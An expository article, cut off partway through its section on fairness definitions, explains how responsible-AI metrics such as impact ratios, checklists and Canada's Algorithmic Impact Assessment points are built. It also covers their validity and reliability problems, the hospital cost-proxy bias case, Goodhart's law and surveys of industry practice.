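# Turning fairness, transparency and accountability into scores: how responsible-AI metrics are built and what they miss

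## How a principle becomes a number

Responsible-AI metrics are numbers for judging whether an AI system meets an ethical principle such as fairness, transparency or accountability. A metric may be the gap between two groups' error rates, a count of the facts a company discloses, a total score on a questionnaire, or an index that combines many such figures. Companies use these metrics to decide whether a product is ready, regulators to decide whether it breaks a rule, and researchers to compare systems.

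Official demand for such numbers is growing. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review that gathered 791 published measures, reports that the European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for ways to measure harm, set limits on unacceptable behaviour and monitor systems in use. But the fairness of a hiring system can't be measured directly, as a person's height can, so somebody has to decide what to count in its place, and the score depends on that decision.

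### Five steps from principle to score

A hypothetical company uses a model to give each application for a warehouse supervisor job a mark from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who gets 70 or more. That 70 is the decision cutoff. In other systems, a mark at or above the cutoff might lead to a loan or a police visit. The company now wants a scorecard for the system, with one line each for fairness, transparency and accountability.

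The company must first define the construct, the thing it wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Fairness could mean that men and women get interviews at equal rates, that equally able applicants get equal treatment, or that the process makes up for past exclusion. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, call this stage systematisation, which narrows a broad cluster of meanings to one explicit definition. They want to keep it separate from the technical work because applicants, lawyers and campaigners can argue about a definition far more easily than about code. They find that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the test. Suppose the company settles on equal access to interviews for men and women.

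Next the company chooses indicators, which are observable items that count towards a score, and proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. An operationalisation is the rule that ties a construct to something observable and gives it a number. The company measures fairness by the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It measures transparency with a checklist of ten facts an applicant might want, such as which data the model uses, and awards a point for each one it publishes. It measures accountability by the median number of days staff take to answer a complaint. All three measures leave something out. For example, a published fact scores a point even if no applicant understands it, and a prompt answer to a complaint may be wrong.

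Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, describes a hiring tool that uses a person's average salary over three years as a proxy for "employee quality", and so carries existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into its rankings. AI has made it easy to draft possible ways of measuring a concept. Choosing among them still takes knowledge of the setting, as *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out for economics.

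Of 400 men who apply, 100 get interviews (25%); of 300 women, 60 do (20%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.80. The company publishes seven of its ten facts, which gives 0.70. It takes 12 days to answer complaints, and that figure needs normalisation, a rescaling to a common range, before it can be compared with the other two scores. If an instant answer scores 1 and a 30-day wait scores 0, then 12 days scores 0.60. If the company had set the zero at 60 days, the same 12 days would have scored 0.80.

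| Line | Indicator | Raw result | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Impact ratio, women to men | 20% against 25% | 0.80 |
| Transparency | Checklist of ten facts | 7 published | 0.70 |
| Accountability | Median days to answer a complaint | 12 days | 0.60 |
| Composite | Plain average of the three | | 0.70 |

*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) lists questions to ask of any such formula, including which inputs break it and how strongly it reacts to small changes. The impact ratio does badly on both. If the company interviews nobody, the ratio is zero divided by zero. If only five women apply and one gets an interview, the ratio is still 0.80. One more interview raises the women's rate from 20% to 40%, so the men now have the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.63.

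The fourth step sets an acceptance threshold, the value of a metric at which the company declares the system good enough. This is separate from the decision cutoff, which sorts applicants. For the fairness line, the company can borrow the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule. As *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains, under this rule every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The imagined system meets this threshold exactly. For the other two lines, the company must decide for itself how much secrecy and delay to tolerate, because data can't settle that question.

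Last, the company combines the lines into a composite score, here a plain average of 0.70. An average allows compensation, meaning a high score on one line can make up for a low score on another. For example, an impact ratio of 0.50 would produce the same 0.70 if the other two lines each rose to 0.80.

### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long measured constructs that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or political ideology, and they judge the results by two standards. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. Validity is how well a score measures the construct it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applied both standards to the study of fair algorithms and argued that many of the harms discussed in that literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

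One of their examples of poor reliability concerns Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A value-added model, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Averaging more measurements reduces random error of this sort because the highs and lows cancel out, but it doesn't remove error that runs in one direction. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so an average over a million profiles would still exaggerate the difference between the sexes. A score can therefore be perfectly repeatable but wrong, with a larger error for one group than another.

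Validity comes in degrees. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), in its account of test theory, applies validity to the interpretation and use of scores, never to the test alone. For example, the company's impact ratio may be decent evidence of equal access to interviews but no evidence about who gets promoted. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, four of which matter most for scorecards.

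A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. In COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. That definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. The people affected can often spot such gaps most easily. Wallach and colleagues imagine a measure of demeaning language built from a list of verbal patterns, and suggest that disabled readers might notice that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

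A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. How reassuring agreement is depends on how good the other measure is. COMPAS, for example, would probably agree with other tools that also rely on arrests.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that played no part in building it. This is a stricter standard than the usual test in machine learning, where developers check a model against data they held back, because a model can pass that test by accurately predicting the wrong quantity.

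Consequential validity covers what happens once people act on the score. School districts dismissed teachers over value-added results, and teachers responded by drilling pupils for the tests. Jacobs adds that the word "fair" can cause harm if it leads people to accept an unequal outcome they would otherwise have questioned.

Content validity is especially hard to establish for fairness because people disagree about what fairness is. In 2016 an investigation by Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sets of figures were compatible, and researchers later proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach read this as a disagreement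 about the construct, over whether fairness requires mistakes to fall equally on both groups or a score to mean the same thing for everyone. They argue that this is a choice between values, and that presenting it as a choice between formulas hides it from the defendants it affects. Their reading does not fit every dispute. For example, whether arrests are a tolerable proxy for crime is a question of operationalisation, which evidence can help answer.

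### A proxy that failed: cost in place of need

The standard example of a bad proxy dates from 2019. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and they rely on commercial models to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as White. Outsiders usually see only such a model's output, but the researchers also had its inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. The hospital automatically marked patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

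The model did not take race into account. It predicted each patient's medical spending in the coming year, as a proxy for need, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A check of predictions against actual costs would therefore have found no racial bias.

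The result changed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the same scores with health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts depend on patients seeing a doctor, so laboratory results and vital signs are an important second check. These also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The explanation was the gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their need.

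In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically marked group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure depends on using a count of conditions to measure need, and that count is also a proxy, though a closer one.

In a second exercise, the team isolated the effect of the proxy by training three new models in the same way on the same patients and changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions made the model only a little worse at predicting spending, with the highest-risk group accounting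 for 12.1% of all costs, down from 16.5%. Doctors, who had the final say on many enrolments, corrected only a small part of the skew.

The model's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Researchers still use the case to test remedies. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reported a method that could identify the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients.

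### Goodhart's law

Nobody was trying to exploit the cost proxy, but scores have further problems when people start aiming at them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how central banks in several countries in the early 1970s picked monetary measures that had moved with inflation and turned them into targets. In most cases the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975, and Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Ceases" is too strong as a general rule, because how much worse a measure becomes depends on the mechanism at work. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several such mechanisms.

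The mildest form can occur without any bad behaviour. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error. Anyone who picks the option with the highest M is selecting partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, and so gets tall players but probably not the best ones. Similarly, if the hiring company tries twenty versions of its model on last month's applicants and keeps the one with the best impact ratio, some of that version's lead is chance, and its ratio will probably be worse next month.

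*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens to a goal when its proxy is pushed up. In the first case, the goal and the error (the gap between proxy and goal) both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the proxy then still raises the goal, but by less. Suppose the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. Among cases where the proxy exceeds a very high bar m, the expected goal is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times m. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, that is two-thirds of m. But within this top group, the correlation between proxy and goal fades towards zero, so the score no longer distinguishes good cases from excellent ones.

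The outcome is worse in the second case, where very large errors are far more common than in a bell curve and tend to occur when the goal's value is low. As the proxy rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. Both results are proofs about assumed distributions. In practice nobody observes the goal or the error, so nobody can check directly which case applies to a particular fairness score.

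Pressure to improve a measure can also push it beyond the range where it tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what their designers planned for. If the company's transparency line had counted published pages, the first ten would probably have helped applicants, but a thousand would have been too many to read.

Organisations can also game a metric deliberately. In the 2000s, hospitals in England faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, made patients queue in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but in a patient survey cited by Thomas and Uminsky, only 69% said they were. Faulty memory may explain some of that gap, but it would not explain why some hospitals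 kept patients in ambulances. The hiring company can easily do something similar by interviewing women it has no intention of hiring, or by sending an automatic reply that stops the complaint clock. Even when nobody is gaming a metric, changing the number directly can stop it from tracking the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

### The case for measuring and the case against

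People who want more measurement usually argue first that it makes comparison possible. Without common tests, a buyer cannot tell which of two hiring systems treats women better, and Wallach and colleagues offer their framework partly as a way to see when two measurements are comparable. Measurement also helps with enforcement, since an inspector can hold a company to an impact ratio of 0.80 far more easily than to a promise to be fair. Repeated measurement reveals drift, and Rismani and colleagues describe measures as feedback that lets people step in before a system moves out of safe bounds. The health-cost case also supports more measurement, because exposing the bad measure required further measurement.

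Critics doubt that the numbers mean what their users think they mean. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are largely useless and misleading because there isn't enough evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Thomas and Uminsky hold that much of what people care about cannot be measured, and that metrics encourage short-term thinking. Jacobs and Wallach worry that people will stop scrutinising a system once it is labelled "fair". Thomas and Uminsky would still keep metrics, provided that users rely on several at once, avoid reducing them to a single score, consider them alongside qualitative accounts, and involve the people most affected. On that advice, the imagined company should publish its three lines and drop the 0.70.

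Researchers have tested such scores in several ways, each of which can answer different questions. Reviews and surveys establish which measures exist and who uses them, but not whether the measures work. Mathematical proofs show what no score can achieve under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Recalculating a score with another cutoff, weight or average shows how much of it depends on its maker's choices, though not which choice was right. Experiments can show cause and effect, such as what else changes when developers optimise a fairness score, but their setting may differ from ordinary use. Simulations trace the consequences of the assumptions built into them and are only as reliable as those assumptions. Observing scores in public use, in hiring audits or welfare offices, shows how companies and agencies behave when a score has consequences for them, but can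 rarely isolate the score's effect because so much else changes at the same time.

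## What reviews and surveys show about the measures in use

The imaginary hiring company chose an impact ratio, a checklist and a response time, but it could have chosen from hundreds of other published measures. Reviewers have counted and sorted these measures, which shows where researchers have put their effort but not whether companies use the measures or what happens when a score is bad. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from interviews and surveys of people who build AI systems.

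### A count of 791 measures

Rismani and colleagues took their 791 measures from 257 peer-reviewed computing papers. They searched the libraries of two large professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE, for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. They also checked reference lists, which added influential work from as early as 2011, and asked three experts what they had missed. After screening 1,618 titles and abstracts, they read 593 papers in full. A paper qualified only if it proposed or applied a measure for one of eleven ethical principles, taken from a 2019 comparison of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and colleagues. The review excluded robots, self-driving cars and other systems with a physical body.

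For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the part of the system it applied to (the input data, the model, the output, the user's interaction with the output, or the whole system), and whether the paper gave a criterion for telling acceptable results from unacceptable ones. They also judged what kind of harm the measure could indicate. For criteria and harms, two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and then settled their differences. The lead author did most of the rest, consulting the second researcher on difficult cases. The harm labels depend more on these two people's judgement than the principle labels do, which are fairly reliable because they largely follow the papers' own wording.

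| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven principles | 79 | about 10% |

The rows add up to more than 791 because 23 measures serve more than one principle. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) published the underlying data in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, with slightly lower shares of 45.0% for fairness and 20.5% for transparency. They probably divided by the number of labels instead of the number of measures. By either calculation, fairness has more than twice as many measures as any other principle, while the remaining measures are spread across dignity, solidarity, sustainability, responsibility and three other principles.

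Most measures apply to parts of a system that a researcher can examine without involving anyone else. The model is assessed by 57.3% of measures and its output by 42.6%, with some counted under both. Only 25.4% assess how people interact with the output, and 16.2% assess the input data. Measures of a whole system are much rarer, and most of those are about energy use. The ease of examining a model and its output probably helps explain why fairness has the most measures. Anyone with a table of predictions and a column for gender can calculate a gap between groups in minutes, and 87.5% of the fairness measures assess the model or its output. By contrast, every measure of dignity in the collection involves the people who use the system.

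A measure of the model alone can miss safety problems. Rismani and colleagues point out that a model can perform well and still be unsafe to use if it sways people too much. Only a few papers, all tracking energy use or carbon emissions, explained how their measures could help monitor a system over the long term.

Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion. Most of these were fairness measures with a standard such as demographic parity, which requires that groups be selected or flagged at equal rates. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The criteria for transparency were even vaguer. One was that a good explanation should be sparse, which leaves open how much detail is too much. A measure doesn't need a criterion if it is used only to compare two models. But a company deciding whether to release a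 product learns little from a score of 0.63 if nobody has said what a bad score would be.

Most seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or a dataset, to harm that users later experienced. One measure in the collection, the HONEST score, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It describes the text well enough, but it doesn't measure who read it or how it affected them. Such scores may well be linked to harm even if no one has tested the link. The study of the hospital cost model came closer than most to testing it because the researchers had patients' health records as well as their scores.

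About 17% of the measures record people's own perceptions, such as how much they trust a system or feel they understand it. The reviewers struggled to link these measures to specific harms, because a person can be content with a system that works badly.

The review's limits affect all these figures. Its search ended in 2023, so it misses measures for AI systems that have appeared since. It left out preprints and focused on computing, so it probably under-represents work from the social sciences and policy. The team searched by the names of principles, so a paper on handling complaints might not appear if it never called the subject responsibility. The review also counted each measure once, regardless of how many companies use it. The shares therefore describe what computing researchers publish and are weak evidence of what companies do.

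### What schemes count as accountability

Accountability is not one of the eleven principles in that list. The closest is responsibility, one of the seven that share 79 measures. Several organisations have still tried to score accountability, and their schemes look quite different from a fairness metric.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published an influential definition of accountability in 2007. An actor is accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The hiring company's 12-day response time is weak evidence of accountability in this sense, because the company's own staff write the answers and nobody else can reject an explanation or make the company put things right. A closer indicator would be how often an outside body demands an explanation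 and how often it overrules the company. Even that would be hard to interpret, because a year without reversals could mean that the company decided well or that the outside body was weak.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, cite Bovens and begin from much the same idea. Working mainly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they drew on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents to produce eleven "process metrics" for accountability:

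| Heading | What the organisation should have |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Clear roles; a governance committee; a stated tolerance for risk; staff training; assessments of competence |
| Auditability | Records of the data's history; records of the model's history; records and logs for the whole system; audits |
| Redressability | A procedure for reporting and handling incidents; backup components |

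Most of the metrics have a yes-or-no answer, and the evidence for a yes is usually a document, such as a job description, a training certificate or an audit report. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss much of the complexity of real systems, and they had not yet tested the catalogue with users.

The catalogue defines accountability more broadly than its metrics measure it. For example, Xia and colleagues include compensation for people harmed by a system under redress, but neither of the two redress metrics requires an organisation to compensate anyone. One covers incident procedures, which would at least lead to corrections if they were good. The other covers backup components, which do less to provide redress. One of the catalogue's examples is the pair of chips in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which must agree on a decision. This may well prevent accidents, but it doesn't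 give an injured passenger anyone to complain to.

Auditing comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it. The catalogue recommends both internal and independent audits, backed by certificates or licences, and a regulator that can refuse a licence is a forum with power. But a yes to "does the organisation conduct audits?" would not distinguish that regulator from a consultant whose report the company can ignore.

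A larger scheme from the same agency covers eight principles, including accountability. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks and merged them into 293. They tested some of these in interviews about eight AI projects, added material from the EU's AI Act and an international standard for AI management, and ended with 245 questions. The questions form a hierarchy, and the answers to detailed questions together give what Lee and colleagues call "a crude metric" for the broader question above them.

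It is fair to call a simple count of yes answers crude. Suppose a broad question about auditing has four detailed ones beneath it, and a project team can answer yes to three. The team scores 75%, even if its one no is to the question of whether anybody acted on the auditor's findings. Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions can lead to a "checkbox mentality", in which a poor document earns the same credit as a good one. They want assessors to ask for evidence with every answer, but say that measuring quality is not the main purpose of the question bank.

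Doing well on both schemes would be weak reassurance, because the six frameworks that Xia and colleagues examined include all five behind the question bank. One of the five is a Canadian government questionnaire that produces a score, which determines the legal duties of the government's departments.

### Canada's questionnaire, point by point

Federal departments in Canada must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of these points, the decision's effects on people and the environment for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation,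 the steps a department takes to manage the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of those points, and measures such as data checks, audit trails, privacy safeguards and a way to challenge decisions account for the other 67.

The department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 out of 77), it reduces the raw score by 15%. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.

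Higher levels bring stricter duties. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Level II or above need peer review. The level also determines the type of review and how far humans must be involved in decisions.

Suppose a department plans a system that picks out benefit claims for investigation, and its risk points come to 98. The level then depends on mitigation as follows:

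| Mitigation points | Share of 77 | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98 | 58.0% | III (high impact) |
| 61 | 79.2% | 98 | 58.0% | III (high impact) |
| 62 | 80.5% | 83.3 | 49.3% | II (moderate impact) |
| 77 | 100% | 83.3 | 49.3% | II (moderate impact) |

One mitigation point moves the system from high impact to moderate, although the same claimants face the same decisions. Departments get no deduction for 61 points or fewer, and the same deduction for any score from 62 to the maximum of 77. One argument for this rule is that it gives departments a reason to complete most of the list instead of a few easy items. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and a system with the full 169 risk points would still be at 85%, well inside Level IV.

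The total also allows compensation between kinds of mitigation. A department could earn none of the 10 points for consultation and still reach 67 out of 77, or 87%, which is enough for the full deduction. (Departments have a separate duty to consult their lawyers, whatever the score.)

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but it can understate risk. A system that would have 88 risk points with full information is at 52.1%, or Level III. If officials cannot answer questions worth four of those points, the total falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the system drops to Level II without any safeguards. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into use, which should catch some of these gaps, and they may have to produce documents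 to support their answers.

The weights also limit how far a system's effects can raise its score. A system with all 52 points for its effects on rights, health, income and so on, and no points for anything else, would score 30.8%, which counts as moderate impact on the scale. That exact case is unlikely, because a system with such serious effects would almost certainly also get points for its data and the type of decision. But less than a third of the points come from what happens to people, even though the word "impact" in the level's name suggests that this is what the score measures.

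The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points for one claims-processing system, on an older version of the scale. The system got no deduction, but its score was still low enough for Level I, where the rules did not require peer review, a gender-based analysis or notice to the people affected.

Raw totals from different years are not comparable. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, with the same deduction rule. Seventy risk points would have meant 56% and Level III then, but would mean 41% and Level II now. The questions have also changed, so the same system might not get 70 points in both versions. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the questionnaire's development,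 the officials in charge describe it as a work in progress.

Canada's approach gives outsiders some means of scrutiny. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish their assessment results before a system goes into use, update them on a schedule, and offer people a way to challenge decisions. But in a consultation on the directive, stakeholders asked the Secretariat for stronger oversight, a public register of systems, and better assessments that were easier to find. These requests mostly concern the forum in Bovens's definition, which a department cannot supply by assessing itself.

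### Can records stand in for answerability?

A score based on documents can miss whether outsiders can hold an employer to account. One imaginary employer has every document in Xia and colleagues' catalogue, including a named owner for its hiring system, complete logs and a yearly internal audit. A rejected applicant who asks for reasons gets a standard letter, and nobody outside the company can question it. A second imaginary employer keeps poor records and has no committee, but a tribunal can demand its reasons, overturn a rejection and order compensation. The first employer would score far better, even though the second is more accountable on Bovens's definition.

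Defenders of documentation can fairly reply that the tribunal could do very little with the second employer. If nobody kept the version of the model that rejected the applicant, or remembers who set the cutoff at 70, the tribunal cannot check the employer's story. Passi and Jackson offer some evidence for this from inside companies. They studied practitioners at work and found that poor records of how a team had built its model and picked its metrics made the results ambiguous and the model's output hard to explain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several that found gaps in documentation. Xia and colleagues point to the problem of "many hands", in which so many people and suppliers contribute to a system that each can blame another. A job description that makes one person answerable helps modestly with this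 problem.

Records are a precondition of accountability, which is a reason to score them differently. If a tribunal can't work without records, then missing records should reduce an accountability score to almost nothing, and having them should not make up for the absence of a tribunal. Adding up yes answers meets neither requirement, because a log adds as much to the score as an outside body with the power to act.

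Documents can mislead even where a forum exists. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many built up personnel departments and formal procedures, which courts came to treat as evidence of good faith even when practice had changed little. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and suspect that it may already be emerging in responsible-AI work. If they are right, a regulator that accepts a high documentation score as proof of good conduct would repeat the courts' mistake.

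### What practitioners report

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who develop AI in industry, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, and some combined methods. According to these studies, staff who tested for bias before about 2022 mostly improvised, sometimes after informal chats with colleagues or a public scandal. Since 2023, studies have more often found regular procedures, specialist staff and free software toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, for testing how fairly a model treats different groups.

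Toolkits have made it easy to produce a fairness score, but users still need to know which one they want. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found practitioners who couldn't explain the difference between disparate impact, which the impact ratio measures, and equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified people in each group are selected. In 2023, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues saw participants try to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Bias can remain even when a model doesn't use the attribute in question, as with the hospital cost model, which took no account of race.

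Rismani and colleagues say that teams also choose measures for convenience, often using whatever is available or whatever they used last time. Practitioners told several research teams that fairness toolkits were built around a model's predictions and gave little help with earlier stages, such as exploring the data. The published measures have the same imbalance, and the toolkits may well pass it from the research literature into companies.

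Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, name a lack of metrics as one of five main obstacles to putting AI principles into practice. A team can lack a suitable metric even with a collection of 791 available. The 367 fairness measures, for example, don't help a product team find out whether its app is good for users' well-being. According to Sadek and colleagues, companies in that position often fall back on technical figures such as click-through rates. Even a team that finds a suitable measure may not know what to do with the result, because almost three-quarters of the published measures have no stated criterion.

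A score also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the studies suggest that this often fails. Data scientists and engineers frequently lack training in explaining a fairness audit to managers, designers or compliance staff. Many product managers and compliance staff feel unprepared to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Researchers have responded with dashboards, written explanations and report templates for non-technical colleagues. These should help, but a manager who understands a dashboard may still not delay a launch because of it.

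People outside the company see even less. Companies now involve users in testing, but usually after the main features are fixed, and often through a researcher who speaks for them. This affects which scores get attention. In 2022, Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US public. The public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy, while practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance. A dashboard designed around its makers' priorities could therefore leave out much of what the public most wants to know.

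Sometimes the people who need a score cannot calculate it. A company that supplies a model may want to check it for bias but have no data on the people it affects, because a customer holds that data. The customer may know little about how the supplier built the model. Cobbe and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about these supply chains in 2023, call the result an "accountability horizon", beyond which nobody can see who did what.

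The evidence is mixed on whether a bad score changes a decision. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe leading firms that have written responsible-AI criteria into purchasing and product development, so that a tool must meet a risk threshold before release. For some staff, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners say that leaders resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and that tight deadlines allow only superficial checks for bias. Few companies have review boards for AI projects, and these boards often lack clear authority. Start-ups find the work even harder because many lack both the money and the time for it.

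*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 responsible-AI tools. Most were small studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, and few tested whether using it changed how anyone developed AI. Berman and colleagues compare this with education, where a US government clearinghouse assesses the evidence that new curricula improve results. AI developers have no equivalent, so a company can find out that its staff like a fairness dashboard but still not know whether it makes the company's products fairer.

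Only three of the 161 papers reported observing people at work, through a method called contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of what researchers know about scores inside companies therefore comes from what practitioners say. Interviews are good for learning about confusion, pressure and workarounds that would never appear in a company's public reports, but much less reliable for learning how often a poor score stopped a launch. People forget, they have employers to protect, and those who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues.

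In 2024 Oldfield and colleagues found that more practitioners considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, but the two groups of respondents differed, which may explain part of the rise. Vaast's study provides stronger evidence because it returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners it had covered in 2020. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, though attitudes can change without affecting which products a company releases. Surveys consistently rank privacy first but disagree about fairness and transparency, which two surveys put near the top and two others ranked below concerns such as safety and reliability.

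The participants in these studies were also a narrow group. Only nine of the 161 papers included people from Asia, and many of the researchers who reported gender and race noted that white, Western men were overrepresented. Most of the studies examine older systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues doubt that the findings apply unchanged to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where development moves faster and the stakes are higher.

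## What the mathematics of fairness metrics proves

A model tested on every fairness metric in a toolkit will usually pass some and fail others. Better engineering often can't fix this, because several of the most popular metrics conflict with one another. The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

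### Five definitions

Suppose a model scores people from two groups, A and B, and flags everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The "outcome" is whatever the model is built to predict, such as a new arrest.

| Definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag, given A) = P(flag, given B) |
| Equal error rates | P(flag, given A and no outcome) = P(flag, given B and no outcome), and P(no flag, given A and outcome) = P(no flag, given B and outcome) |
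| Equal precision | P(outcome, given A and flag) = P(outcome, given B and flag) |
| Calibration | P(outcome, given A and score s) = P(outcome, given B and score s), for every s |
| Individual fairness | For any two people x and y, their chances of a flag differ by at most d(x, y) |

Demographic parity rests on the idea that groups should receive a benefit or burden in proportion to their size. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

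Equal error rates express the idea that people who behave alike deserve to be treated alike. If defendants who never reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, those in the higher-scoring group have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

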